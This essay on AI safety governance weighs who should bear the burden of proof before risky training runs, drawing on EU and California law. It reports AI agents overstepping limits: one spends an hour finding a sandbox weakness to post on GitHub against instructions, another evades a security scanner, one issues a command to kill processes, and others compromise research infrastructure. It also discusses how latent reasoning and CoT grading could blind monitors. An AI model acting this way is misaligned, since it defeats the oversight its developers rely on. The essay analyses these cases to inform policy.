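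It would ban particular runs, though, and research could end the ban. A team that cannot justify training a highly capable agent may still be able to justify training a smaller one, study its motives and come back with better evidence. This defense works less well for Byrnes's rule, because the rule applies from the start, when a team has only its reasoning to offer.

Before any team applies, judges could publish a hypothetical safety argument that they would accept. This would help show whether the requirement is a burden teams can meet or is in effect a ban. Judges might be able to write such an argument for a run at ten times the current scale, which would give teams an example to follow. If they cannot imagine an acceptable argument for a run at a thousand times the current scale, teams would learn that before spending months trying to write one.

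## Two cases in which AI developers had to decide

AI developers have faced two decisions that call for a safety argument of this kind. One is whether to build language models that reason in numbers instead of readable text. Published research on such models covers mainly small ones, so a company would still have to decide whether to scale the approach. The other is how to train agents that work alone for hours or days. OpenAI went ahead with such agents in 2026, then paused parts of the work three times within a few months.

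### Reasoning that people can read

A language model writes one *token* (a word or part of a word) at a time. It chooses each token by passing its input through a fixed number of layers of calculation. A hard problem can take more steps than there are layers, so reasoning models write out intermediate steps, called a *chain of thought* (CoT), and read them back as they go.

Korbak, Balesni and colleagues (2025) point out in *Chain of Thought Monitorability* that in the transformer, the design behind nearly all leading models, later layers can pass results back to earlier ones only through the text the model writes as it reasons. Long enough reasoning therefore has to pass through that text. People can usually follow it because the model learned to write from human examples.

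A monitor can read a model's chain of thought and flag anything suspicious. Models have often written down what they were about to do, for example "Let's hack" before exploiting a flaw in their reward. Korbak and colleagues, who include researchers from OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Anthropic and Britain's AI Security Institute, consider monitoring a useful but fragile extra layer of protection. Some harmful actions take little reasoning, and a harmless-looking chain of thought is not strong evidence that a model is safe.

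### Coconut and its successors

In *Training Large Language Models to Reason in a Continuous Latent Space*, Hao, Sukhbaatar and colleagues (2024) introduced Coconut, short for "chain of continuous thought", a method that lets a model reason without writing its steps as text. They observed that a model spends about the same computation on each word in a chain of thought, even though most words only make the sentences fluent and a few require real planning.

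Just before it picks a token, a model holds a list of numbers, its hidden state h. Normally it turns h into a probability for every token in its vocabulary, picks one token x, and converts x into a new list of numbers e(x), which becomes the next input. Coconut leaves out the token:

- Ordinary reasoning: h → x → e(x) → next input
- Coconut: h → next input

Picking a token discards most of what h contains. If the model keeps h instead, it can keep several possible next steps open. In one logic puzzle about invented creatures, the model's most probable next step after one continuous thought was "lempus", at 33 per cent. After two, it was "rorpus", at 87 per cent, which is on a different branch. A model that had written "lempus" would already have been on the wrong branch.

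The researchers first trained the model on ordinary written reasoning. They then replaced the first written step with continuous thoughts, then the first two, and so on until no written reasoning remained. They scored the model only on the remaining text, so training did not reward it for preserving the replaced steps in a form that anyone could recover.

The results below come from GPT-2, a small model from 2019. GSM8k is a set of school math problems, and ProsQA contains the logic puzzles.

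| Method | GSM8k correct | Tokens | ProsQA correct | Tokens |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Written chain of thought | 42.9% | 25.0 | 77.5% | 49.4 |
| Answer only | 16.5% | 2.2 | 76.7% | 8.2 |
| Coconut | 34.1% | 8.2 | 97.0% | 14.2 |
| Coconut's training stages without the continuous thoughts | 21.6% | 2.3 | 95.5% | 8.2 |

Fewer tokens make answers faster and cheaper. On the mathematics problems, Coconut needed about a third as many tokens as written reasoning, but it solved fewer problems correctly. On the puzzles, it used fewer tokens and was much more accurate, but the last row shows that the training stages alone produced nearly all of that improvement. The continuous thoughts made a clear difference only in mathematics, where they raised the score from 21.6 to 34.1 per cent. Training is also awkward because the computer has to calculate the continuous thoughts one after another.

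Later work has added methods, but little of what has been published so far is at large scale. *Dynamics Within Latent Chain-of-Thought* (2026) examines Coconut and a newer method, CODI, which trains a model to match the hidden states of a version that reasons in text. Its largest model has about four billion parameters, far fewer than a leading commercial model. *Hybrid Reasoning Agents* (October 2026) still uses Coconut for comparison. It also tests Soft Thinking, which feeds the model a weighted mixture of possible next words and so stays closer to language.

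### Who answers for a lost safeguard

Korbak and colleagues ask developers to measure how well monitors can use a model's chain of thought, publish the results in the report released with the model, and take them into account when deciding whether to train or deploy a model. They say a developer whose new architecture lacks readable reasoning "might consider whether to proceed" and, if it deploys the model, document the decision.

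That is a light duty, since it requires a decision and a written record but no argument that would satisfy anyone else. A company could also finish training the model before it had to explain the choice. The paper is cautious partly because a firm promise to preserve today's chains of thought could rule out better safety methods, such as training a model to reason in safer ways.

Latent reasoning, or reasoning in hidden states, is an unusual hazard because it removes a way of noticing bad behaviour but need not cause that behaviour. A critic who had to demonstrate the harm in a working model would find this harder the less anyone could see of the model's reasoning. But she can easily describe the mechanism. LeCun's complaint that there is no design to discuss does not apply here, since Hao and colleagues published both the design and the code.

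Suppose an agent misbehaves in 1,000 tasks. A monitor that sees only its actions catches 700 of them, and one that also reads its reasoning catches 950. If developers switch the agent to latent reasoning, which the monitor can't read, the number missed rises from 50 to 300, even though the agent misbehaves no more often. These figures are invented, but OpenAI's *Evaluating chain-of-thought monitorability* (2025) says that monitoring chains of thought can be far more effective than monitoring actions and outputs alone.

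This gives proponents a burden they could meet, because they would only have to show that other safeguards catch about as much as the old monitor did, not that the new model is safe. They could train two versions of a model, one with each kind of reasoning, plant the same faults in both and compare how many the monitors find. It makes sense to ask this of the proponents because they chose the change and have both models. The question hardly matters for a model the size of GPT-2, which is too weak to do much damage whether or not anyone can read its reasoning.

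The comparison allows for the objection that readable reasoning may not last anyway. Korbak and colleagues themselves warn that more reinforcement learning could make chains of thought drift away from ordinary English. If monitoring the text no longer reveals much, the proponent has little to replace.

Researchers have begun to build the necessary tools. *A Pragmatic Way to Measure Chain-of-Thought Monitorability* (2025) uses an ordinary language model to rate whether a reader could follow the reasoning and whether any of it is missing. OpenAI has released the code for its monitorability score and some of its tests, so outsiders can repeat part of the comparison, but it held back tests that use private or restricted data.

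Replacing the safeguard would be harder than measuring its loss. *A Concrete Roadmap towards Safety Cases based on Chain-of-Thought Monitoring* (2025) suggests that developers might train a second model to translate hidden reasoning into text. Hao and colleagues reported a modestly encouraging result: when they converted Coconut's first continuous thought into words, it often matched an intermediate quantity in the calculation. But recovering a number from a school mathematics problem is much simpler than recovering an agent's reasons for deleting a file.

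### The accidental grading of chains of thought

A company can also damage this safeguard without deciding to. In May 2026, OpenAI disclosed that it had exposed chains of thought to *graders*, the language models that score an agent's attempts, during some of its training. In its September guidelines, the company later warned against this because a model can learn to please the grader.

OpenAI discovered the mistake when it built a system to detect such grading and ran it on past training. It argued that the mistake had probably done no substantial damage, because the affected graders gave much the same rewards whether or not they saw the reasoning, and the models' monitorability scores stayed fairly constant during the affected training. OpenAI repeated the training of GPT-5.4 Instant and again found no effect on the score, but it did not repeat the training of GPT-5.4 Thinking.

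Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation, saw an early draft. Its reviewer mostly agrees with OpenAI in *A review of “Investigating the consequences of accidentally grading CoT during RL”* and estimates that OpenAI's evidence removes about 80 per cent of the extra concern the news would otherwise have caused. Both of OpenAI's tests would reveal a large effect but could miss a small one that still matters.

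The review gives an example. The affected grader scored 1.5 per cent of GPT-5.4 Thinking's attempts. Imagine that the model mentioned a desire for power in one in 1,000 of those, and that the grader lowered the reward only then. The share of all attempts involved would be

0.015 × 0.001 = 0.000015

or 15 in a million. Neither test would be likely to notice, yet in a large enough training run the model might learn to stop mentioning the desire. The reviewer thinks something of this sort is unlikely, at perhaps 3 per cent. Even then, a monitor would probably still catch the model taking harmful actions. What developers would lose is an early sign that its motives were bad.

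The size of the training run therefore matters, but OpenAI keeps it secret for commercial reasons. The company reported experiments in which various amounts of grading pressure did not change several features of the reasoning. All but one of these experiments involved more affected samples than any released model. Redwood found them convincing for the features OpenAI tested, but not necessarily for rare remarks about bad motives, which might respond to training at a different rate.

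The reviewer also says that readers who give OpenAI the benefit of the doubt will find its conclusion reasonable, while those who suspect it of reporting only favourable results will find the post "absolutely not convincing". In legal terms, OpenAI met a duty to produce evidence, but whether it met a duty to persuade depends on the reader. The review improved the evidence because OpenAI added answers to Redwood's most important questions. However, Redwood checked the company's reasoning rather than its training data, and OpenAI's staff told the reviewer that one scenario was unlikely but could not share their reasons.

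Anthropic made the same kind of mistake, exposing chains of thought in 8 per cent of the reinforcement learning episodes for three models. Redwood Research's *Anthropic repeatedly accidentally trained against the CoT, demonstrating inadequate processes* notes that Anthropic's published risk assessment did not rely much on readable reasoning. The error therefore weakened Anthropic's safety argument less than it would have weakened one based on monitoring.

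Neither company chose to give up a safeguard, so a rule that applies only when a team adopts a new architecture would have missed both mistakes. OpenAI also found its mistake after it had released some of the models. A developer that relies on readable reasoning would have to keep checking that the reasoning is still readable.

### The long-running model

In the second case, in 2026, OpenAI gave some of its staff access to a model that could work alone for very long periods and had disproved a well-known conjecture in geometry. *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (2026) describes failures that the company's existing tests had missed. Readable reasoning helped OpenAI understand what went wrong.

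In one incident, the model was working on a public contest to train a small language model in as few steps as possible. Staff had told it to post its results only on Slack, the company's chat system, but it followed the contest's instructions to post on GitHub, a public site for sharing code. It spent an hour finding a weakness in its *sandbox*, the closed environment that was supposed to keep it off outside sites, and then published its work. Earlier models had stopped at the same barrier. Nobody was harmed, and OpenAI soon closed the post, but it could not withdraw the method because other entrants had already seen it. Several later records built on that method.

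In another failure, the model tried to obtain private solutions that other systems had submitted, and got past a security scanner that had blocked its first attempt. Its reasoning and its comments to the user both described what it was doing. If the model had reasoned in hidden states, OpenAI would have had only the comments and the actions as evidence.

The older tests were designed for shorter tasks, and the older controls checked one action at a time. Over many hours, a model can take a series of steps that each look acceptable but together lead to a result nobody would have approved.

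OpenAI paused access and turned the failures into new tests. It trained the model to remember its instructions during long tasks and gave users a better view of what the model was doing. The new monitor follows a whole session and can halt it. OpenAI restored limited access only after the replay test.

In one of the cases that the monitor missed and OpenAI judged low-severity, the model issued a command to kill every process it had permission to stop on its machine. The command failed only because it timed out. The rating may be fair, because the damage would have stayed on one machine, but OpenAI was evaluating its own safeguard. It also didn't say how many replays it ran, only that the set was small. If there were 20 and the monitor missed nothing serious in any of them, the true rate of serious misses could still be as high as 14 per cent, at 95 per cent confidence. OpenAI added that it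 had seen no serious circumvention in the several weeks since restoring access.

This is good evidence for learning by trial. Probably nobody could have written the right tests in advance, because nobody had seen a model spend an hour looking for a way out. The debugging loop worked, but under favourable conditions. Few people had access, someone was watching, the mistakes did little harm, and the model did not conceal what it was doing.

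### What OpenAI had already begun

While OpenAI was dealing with this model, it was also training several new research models that were not for release. It had begun reinforcement learning on them in May and June, and one later drove the break-in at Hugging Face. On 20 July, the day it published its account of the long-running model, OpenAI shut down the container service that kept its training jobs in separate sealed environments. It had discovered that agents had compromised its research infrastructure, according to Help Net Security's *OpenAI just hit a milestone on the road to self-improving AI*.

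OpenAI had restored access to the long-running model several weeks before 20 July, so it must have known by then that a persistent model may look for holes in its sandbox. It improved the safeguards around that model but apparently did not apply the lesson to every training environment in time. OpenAI later acknowledged that its monitoring had not covered all training and other runs in which models used tools.

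A written argument in May might have helped. The team would have had to explain why an agent trained for long tasks would stay in its sandbox, and an honest answer might have been that earlier models stopped when something blocked them. The GitHub incident would have shown that this was no longer true, and every other run that relied on the same assumption would have come up for review. But the team might instead have written a confident paragraph about the strength of the sandbox and carried on. A written argument also would not have revealed the model's persistence, because somebody had to run the model to discover it.

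### The August pause

Fortune's *OpenAI says it paused AI training for two weeks* (2026) reports that the agents had broken into four services besides Hugging Face. OpenAI first stopped its leading models from running in research clusters wherever they could execute code or use tools that reached the internet, then decided job by job which work could resume.

On 7 August, OpenAI concluded that Astra, an upcoming model, might have critical hacking ability. Axios' *OpenAI slows release of Astra model citing cyber capabilities* (2026) reports that Astra had played no part in the break-in, so its ability alone was enough to slow its development under the company's framework.

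On 18 August, OpenAI announced that it had paused reinforcement learning for two weeks on its latest models intended for release. Axios' *OpenAI to rewrite its safety rules post-Hugging Face* (2026) reports that the company insisted the new measures were not simply a reaction to the break-in. OpenAI also stressed that the pause had not halted all research.

OpenAI put the burden of proof on the people who wanted its largest run by holding it back until smaller runs had provided more evidence of alignment and of working safeguards. But it did not publish a standard of proof, such as a rate of bad behaviour that would have kept the run on hold, so outsiders could not judge whether the evidence was good enough.

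OpenAI set a more precise rule for its new monitoring system. Detectors inspect a model's internal activity at every token and pass anything worrying to more powerful AI investigators. If these find a likely breach of a critical security boundary, the system alerts staff, who have 30 minutes to establish that it is a false alarm. If they cannot, they are expected to pause the activity. The burden of proof is therefore on those who want the work to continue, since inconclusive evidence leads to a pause. A mistaken pause does little harm because staff can restart a training job, so this strict rule is much easier to accept than a halt to a whole research direction.

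According to Axios, Anthropic said its own guardrails prevented the kind of behaviour that might require a pause.

### The September pause

OpenAI soon argued that public policy should place this burden on developers. On 9 September, Chris Lehane, who runs the company's global affairs, wrote that confidence in safety "must increasingly set the pace of AI progress" (Lehane, 2026, *The AI policy window is open. We need to act*). He called for developers to be required to monitor for misaligned behaviour and demonstrate that their safeguards work. He added that Astra now had to pass an alignment evaluation before wider use inside OpenAI.

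Less than two weeks later, a research model exploited a configuration error and gained limited internet access. OpenAI paused the training of its most capable models for 11 days. The company said its monitor had detected the incident, according to The Insider's *OpenAI внедрила систему Control Room, которая за 35 секунд останавливает ИИ-модель*, a Russian-language report on OpenAI's controls.

This time OpenAI had teams of AI agents attack its barriers before it resumed training. The agents escaped from sandboxes, moved between systems and reached the internet, according to The Tribune's *OpenAI resumes frontier AI model training after 11-day pause over security concerns*. OpenAI repaired the weaknesses and resumed on 1 October. It said it had found no route to the internet that agents "could trivially exploit while concealing their activity", but a less trivial route may exist.

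The conditions OpenAI described for restarting were about security, monitoring and the ability to shut models down, so they supported a control argument, not a trustworthiness argument. This was reasonable for a restart after a containment failure.

METR and Redwood provided some outside evidence on 22 October. In a pilot review earlier that year, they had found several new weaknesses in OpenAI's internal system, one of which could have let agents keep hundreds of actions from being monitored. According to The Straits Times' *OpenAI resumes frontier AI training after security overhaul* (2026), OpenAI said it had fixed every weakness that affected its working safeguards, but the reviewers had not verified this.

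Most of what outsiders know about these episodes still comes from OpenAI. Its accounts of the failures are fairly believable, since a company has little reason to invent an escape by its own agents. Its claims about the repairs deserve more doubt, because concluding that they worked allows training to continue.

### Developments since October

In November, OpenAI introduced Control Room, a system that can stop a model anywhere in its research infrastructure within 35 seconds. The Insider reports that every job in which a model acts as an agent must now have an approved safety justification. If Control Room fails, leading research models stop working until it recovers. OpenAI planned to extend this rule to its other models within days. The default has changed considerably since May, when monitoring did not cover every run with tools.

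Jakub Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist, wants something similar for the whole industry, as in the plan for shared safety checks described earlier. He suggests that developers might have to show, for example, an alternative to the systems that read a model's reasoning, according to the Brazilian report *Cientista-chefe da OpenAI propõe limite até IA ser mais segura* (Exame, 2026). He apparently does not expect readable reasoning to be enough for much more capable models.

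Pachocki suggests tracking progress partly by how well a model predicts the next token in a fixed body of text. On OpenAI's internal code, the prediction error fell from about 0.99 for GPT-3.5 to 0.91 for GPT-4. He thinks new abilities may appear between 0.68 and 0.70, but does not know which ones. Developers could use a measure like this to decide when to stop and produce an argument, even before anyone has identified a particular hazard. But laboratories use different data, and later training can make a model more capable without changing this number, so he proposes combining several measures.

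Development has continued, and OpenAI released GPT-6.2 Astra on 17 November. A week later, Exame's *Novas IAs já são poderosas demais para serem lançadas* (2026) relayed an Axios report in which staff at OpenAI and Anthropic said that some unreleased models were more capable and harder to control in internal tests. The companies were discussing whether to keep future models inside the laboratory or stop training more advanced ones, but had not adopted either as a general policy.

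On 30 November, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, announced that the company would delay the start of training for its next flagship model by at least six weeks, until January. UA.News' *A six-week pause and a “cap” on superintelligence* (2026) quotes him as saying that no safety incident had caused the delay. Anthropic had decided to require better alignment and security than it then had, and Amodei said it would wait longer if progress by January was unsatisfactory. Smaller experiments continued. Amodei also proposed a law requiring companies to assess the risks before each new training run.

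Anthropic's delay is closer than OpenAI's two-week pause to what people who want early arguments have in mind, because Anthropic held back a model that did not exist yet and so could not have misbehaved. But the company was reasoning from recent incidents as well as from a design. KTVU's *Anthropic CEO announces delay in training company's latest AI model* lists the incidents of the preceding months, including Anthropic's discovery in July that Claude had hacked three organisations.

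## Who would apply the rule, and to whom

Existing law requires less than Amodei's proposal to make companies assess the risks before each new training run. The European Union and California have passed laws on advanced AI, but most of the duties apply only when a model is very large or ready for use, so a team trying a new training method on a small model has almost no duties to regulators.

### Research under the EU AI Act

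Article 2 of the AI Act, the EU's main law on AI, excludes much research from the law. Article 2(6) exempts models and systems built and used for the "sole purpose of scientific research and development". Article 2(8), reproduced in Mishcon de Reya's *Article 2*, exempts research, testing and development on any model before a company puts it on the market or into service, except for tests in real-world conditions. According to the Act's preamble (artificialintelligenceact.eu), the law should respect freedom of science.

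Pistillo (2025), in *Internal Deployment in the EU AI Act*, argues that the Act's exemption for science does not cover research aimed at a product. He compares it with an exemption in EU chemicals law for scientific work done in controlled conditions with less than one tonne of a substance a year. Official guidance on that law treats a campaign to scale up production as product development. By analogy, a small contained experiment with a new training method would count as science, and a run meant to scale the method probably would not. But the AI Act has no equivalent of the one-tonne limit.

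Article 2(8) matters more to most teams. Apollo Research reads it as exempting experiments and all training until the first deployment, whether internal or external. On that reading, a company could scale a method as far as it likes before deployment without the Act applying.

The Act's rules for general-purpose models complicate this. They have applied since 2 August 2025, according to Prighter's *Chapter 13 (Art. 102 — 113)*. Developers of the most capable models must assess and reduce serious risks. The European Commission's *Guidelines on the scope of the obligations for general-purpose AI models* (2025) say a model's life begins with its large pre-training run, which excludes smaller experiments beforehand. Before that run, the developer should estimate how much computation it will use. If the total will exceed 10²⁵ operations, the developer must notify the Commission within two weeks.

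One way to reconcile the two sets of rules is to hold that a company that later releases a model also has duties during its training, while a model that nobody ever sells or uses stays outside the Act. Internal use is harder to classify. The Commission counts a model as on the market if a company uses it for internal work that is essential to a product or service for others, or that affects people's rights in the EU. Pistillo thinks the Act probably covers most internal use but considers the question open. The Commission's guidelines are not binding, and only the EU's Court of Justice can settle what the Act means.

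The Act's voluntary code of practice comes closer to the rule in dispute. Pistillo reports that companies following the code should continue developing a model only if its systemic risks, meaning large-scale risks from the most capable models, are acceptable. The company must show that the risks are acceptable, but it also makes the first judgement about whether it has done so.

The Commission has also explicitly assigned the burden of proof. A developer whose model passes 10²⁵ operations may argue that the model is not among the most capable, but the developer must supply the evidence, and its duties continue while the Commission decides. Promised safeguards do not help its case, because the Commission is deciding whether the rules apply to the model, and a model with good safeguards still needs supervision. The developer has to prove only that the model belongs outside the stricter rules,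 not that it is safe. A regulator can therefore set a clear default for inconclusive evidence.

The Commission's power to fine developers of general-purpose models took effect on 2 August 2026, a year after the developers' duties did. The European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), which amended the Act in July 2026, postponed the main rules for high-risk uses of AI to December 2027 and August 2028. It did not change the research exemptions or the dates for general-purpose models.

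Academic researchers may not realise that the AI Act could apply to them. *Beware! The AI Act Can Also Apply to Your AI Research Practices* (2025) argues that ordinary scientific publication can bring them under it. The Commission lists uploading a model to a public repository as an example of putting it on the market. If Apollo Research is right about Article 2(8), publishing a modest model could trigger legal duties sooner than training a much stronger one in private.

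### Internal use under California's SB 53

California's governor signed SB 53 on 29 September 2025, and it took effect on 1 January 2026, according to Goodwin's *California Moves to Regulate Frontier AI With a Focus on Catastrophic Risk* (2025). AGORA's *California SB 53 September 2025* (2025) defines a frontier model as a general model trained with more than 10²⁶ operations, counting those used in any later reinforcement learning. Developers of these models have the heaviest duties if they and their affiliates together have annual revenue above $500 million.

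These large developers must publish a framework explaining how they manage catastrophic risk. The law defines this as a material risk of contributing to more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than $1 billion in damage, in a single incident. The framework must explain how they review the risk before they release a model or use it extensively inside the company. It must also cover the risk that a model used internally gets around human oversight.

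A large developer sends California's Office of Emergency Services a summary of its assessments of internal use every three months, or on another reasonable schedule that it chooses. The public does not see these summaries. According to an analysis by the state legislature, late amendments removed the assessments from the bill's public disclosure rules and cut the maximum penalty from $10 million to $1 million.

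Under SB 53, a company does not need anyone's approval to train a model. It could report an alarming risk from internal use and carry on, as long as it followed its own framework and told the truth. In legal terms, it has a duty to produce evidence but not to persuade anyone that the model is safe.

The law could still help critics who have no access to a company's logs. Developers must report serious incidents within 15 days, including cases in which a model deceives them to escape monitoring in a way that makes a catastrophe materially more likely. From 2027, the state will publish an anonymised summary of these reports each year. Critics may learn from it that such deception has happened, but not which training method produced it.

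### A new method that needs less computing power

If training an agent capable of running a small company took 3 × 10²⁶ operations with today's best method, a developer who trained one would exceed both the European and the Californian thresholds. But researchers keep finding ways to get the same ability from less computation. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues) cites an estimate that the amount needed falls by a factor of three each year. The paper comes from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a research group that considers advanced AI extremely dangerous.

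| | Operations needed | Above California's 10²⁶? | Above the EU's 10²⁵? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Today | 3 × 10²⁶ | Yes | Yes |
| After one year | 1 × 10²⁶ | No | Yes |
| After four years | 3.7 × 10²⁴ | No | No |
| With a new method that is 100 times as efficient | 3 × 10²⁴ | No | No |

A hundredfold improvement in one step would be extraordinary. Scher and colleagues cite an estimate that the transformer reduced the computation needed by a factor of 7.2. Even a 7.2-fold reduction would bring the run in this example down to about 4.2 × 10²⁵ operations, well below California's threshold.

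California's revenue test leaves another gap. A start-up that had raised billions of dollars but sold nothing could train an enormous model without having to publish a risk framework or send the state summaries of internal use. It would still have to report serious incidents and publish some basic facts when it released the model.

The Commission's test for a general-purpose model also reflects how developers build AI today. The test is whether a model was trained with more than 10²³ operations and can generate language, or make images or video from text. One example the Commission gives of a model outside the rules was trained with 10²⁴ operations, but only to play chess or video games. An agent of the kind Silver and Sutton describe might spend its early training in simulated worlds and look much like a game-playing program. The guidelines do cover an unusually general model that fails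 the usual test, but someone must first recognise that it is general.

Lawmakers foresaw some of this. *Article 51* requires the Commission to adjust its threshold when necessary to reflect better algorithms, and the Commission can also designate a model below the threshold. California's legislature wrote that models from smaller companies may one day pose catastrophic risks, and the state must review its definitions every year from 2027. A yearly review would probably come too late for a method that other developers can copy in a few weeks.

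A better trigger might be a run's computation multiplied by the method's gain in efficiency. A run using the hundredfold method would then count as 3 × 10²⁶ operations, the same as the older run it replaces. Teams often measure this gain already, because it is the result they want to publish. But a gain in small runs may not last in larger ones, and a team could compare its method with an unusually efficient alternative to make the gain look small. The calculation also fails if the new method can do something the old one cannot do at any scale.

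### Four possible judges

Someone must also read the team's safety argument and decide whether it is good enough.

| Judge | What the judge can see | What the judge stands to gain | What the judge could stop |
|---|---|---|---|
| The researchers | The code, the logs and every failed run | Publications, money and pride if the work continues | Their own runs, immediately |
| A company board | What staff report, and more if directors ask | Profit from going ahead, but also protection from scandal and lawsuits | Any project in the company |
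| An outside reviewer or funder | What the team agrees to show, or must show to get a grant | Further contracts for a reviewer, a successful project for a funder | Usually nothing for a reviewer, its own payments for a funder |
| A state | What the law lets officials demand | Public safety, but also tax revenue and military advantage | Any run in its territory, if officials have the power and hear of it in time |

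The researchers know the most about their idea and are often the only people who could judge it before the first experiment. Scientists do sometimes stop their own work, as Berg and his colleagues did. But a team that believes in its method will find it hard to notice what is wrong with it, and a less scrupulous rival can ignore its decision to stop.

A board can stop much more, but few directors could tell a safe reward function from a dangerous one, so they would depend on staff whose careers may benefit from the training run. Directors could reduce that dependence by hiring their own expert and asking for the strongest argument against going ahead.

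Outside reviewers can supply the missing skill without having the same stake in the project. METR and Redwood found weaknesses that OpenAI had missed, but they had not verified the repairs. A reviewer who has no right to see the repairs and no power to delay the run can only advise. Funders have more power over researchers who need their money, and some use it by refusing to pay for mirror life. They have almost no power over a company with other investors.

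States have the strongest powers. Under the July 2026 amendments, the EU's AI Office can enter a developer's premises, examine its data and demand explanations of AI systems built on the developer's own general-purpose models. But Article 2(8) may exempt systems that are still in the research stage. Officials may also lack the knowledge to judge what they see. Scher and colleagues say that nobody, including regulators, knows how to align advanced AI with human values.

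Dividing the work among several parties would avoid some of these weaknesses. The researchers could write the argument, a reviewer they did not choose could assess it, and the state could guarantee the reviewer's access and enforce a decision to wait. This process would be too slow to require for every small experiment, but reasonable for a training run that takes months to plan.

### Prohibiting research by category

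Scher and colleagues doubt that anyone can yet recognise a good safety argument for *superintelligence*, meaning AI substantially smarter than people at every mental task. They propose an international agreement, led by the United States and China, that would prevent anyone from building it until people can do so safely.

The agreement would prohibit training runs above 10²⁴ operations. Developers would need approval and monitoring for runs between 10²² and 10²⁴, but not for smaller ones. Several existing models exceeded the upper limit in training, including DeepSeek-R1, a Chinese reasoning model that used about 4 × 10²⁴ operations.

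The proposal would also prohibit some research by subject, whatever its scale. Researchers could not work on algorithms that advance general AI towards superintelligence or make the agreement harder to verify. They could continue to work on specialised systems such as self-driving cars. The restrictions might later extend to approaches other than today's neural networks. During monitored runs, inspectors would check that developers used only approved methods, perhaps from a published list. A new method would not be on such a list, so it would be prohibited by default.

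Scher and colleagues concede that restricting research is "controversial and normally a bad idea", but defend it partly by citing the same estimate that efficiency triples each year. Their agreement would allow up to 16 of Nvidia's H100 chips, worth about $500,000 in 2025, outside monitored buildings. If the trend continued, a developer could do the work of those 16 chips with about five after one year and one after three, and inspectors would eventually have to watch ordinary computers.

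The conditions for lifting the restrictions might include years of success in solving alignment problems, agreement that the methods work for superintelligence, and strong controls on misuse. These conditions depend on the progress of a whole field, so no single team could meet them by writing a better safety argument.

The Statement on Superintelligence of October 2025, which tens of thousands of people signed, also calls for a conditional ban. Scher and colleagues report that the ban would last until scientists broadly agree that the work "will be done safely and controllably" and the public strongly supports it. A technical argument could not satisfy the second condition, because even a perfectly safe superintelligence might put most people out of work or give a few people enormous power, and the public has a fair claim to a say in that.

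These conditions do not specify who decides when scientists agree. The prohibition might never end if a few determined sceptics can prevent a consensus, or it might end too soon if the builders choose which experts count. A standing panel with a published list of members and a voting rule would make the standard clearer, though people would fight over the appointments.

### Objections to restricting research

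To enforce a research ban, governments would have to monitor researchers as well as machines. The MIRI proposal mentions interviews, whistleblowers and intelligence gathering. It estimates that only thousands or tens of thousands of people have the relevant skills, and notes that the United States already restricts publication of some nuclear research. Monitoring therefore seems feasible, but researchers might still object to losing the right to pursue or publish an idea. It would also be hard to define which research is banned, since an algorithm that helps a robot plan may help a general agent plan too. These are strong objections to the MIRI proposal, but weak ones to a rule that requires writing a few pages before a large run.

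Such rules could also favour large companies, which can more easily spare staff for the paperwork. Exempting small teams would avoid this, but an efficient new method could then escape the rules again. Governments could instead pay for the outside review and provide a short standard form. A prohibition, by contrast, would stop the largest firms from training bigger models, but because people could keep using existing AI, the firms that already owned the best models would keep their lead.

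The most serious objection is that less careful developers would take over the work. Suppose a careful team has a 2 per cent chance of causing a catastrophe with a new approach. A careless rival would have a 6 per cent chance, but will take up the approach only if the careful team stops. Halting the careful team then reduces the danger only if the chance that the rival takes over is below one in three. These figures are invented, but anyone who wants a halt needs to estimate how likely a rival is to take over.

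Scher and colleagues estimate that if the United States paused alone, the nearest Chinese company would catch up in about six months, and that a joint pause by the two countries without worldwide enforcement might last a couple of years before someone else caught up. They therefore want a global agreement, though they admit that governments do not yet have the will to make one. A light duty is easier to defend than a long halt, because a developer with a six-month lead can spend two months on a safety argument and still be ahead.

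The AI Act's rules on release cover anyone who sells in the EU, including companies that move abroad. But moving could prevent European regulators from seeing a company's early research.

### Who would notice that a line had been crossed

Many of these difficulties are smaller if the burden grows with scale. A team could test a new reward function in a simulation without asking anyone. Before a run ten times as large, it would write down its argument and send it to an outside reader. Before a run that might produce an agent able to evade its controls, it would have to persuade a reviewer who could block the run.

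The default could change as the scale increases. For a modest increase, the team could go ahead unless the reviewer objected within, say, 30 days. For a very large run, the team would have to wait for the reviewer's approval. An overworked reviewer would then delay only the few runs where a mistake could be disastrous.

Somebody still has to notice when a team reaches the next level. Computing power is the easiest thing for outsiders to check, since a very large training run needs thousands of expensive chips, but the EU relies on developers to count and report their own operations. The MIRI inspectors would have physical access to the chips, but they could overlook a small machine running a much better algorithm.

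Only the team would see an unexpected jump in ability when it happened. Other researchers might learn of it from a paper, and by then anyone could copy the method. The Commission can act on warnings from a panel of scientists, but the panel also needs to hear about the method. A rule for new approaches therefore depends heavily on members of small teams being willing to speak up.

SB 53 strengthens protection for whistleblowers, although legislators removed contractors from that protection before the bill passed. Teams could also agree in advance what result would oblige them to report, such as matching the standard method with a tenth of the computation. Reporting should burden them very little, because if a notice automatically led to a six-month halt, a team would have a good reason not to measure how much better its method was.
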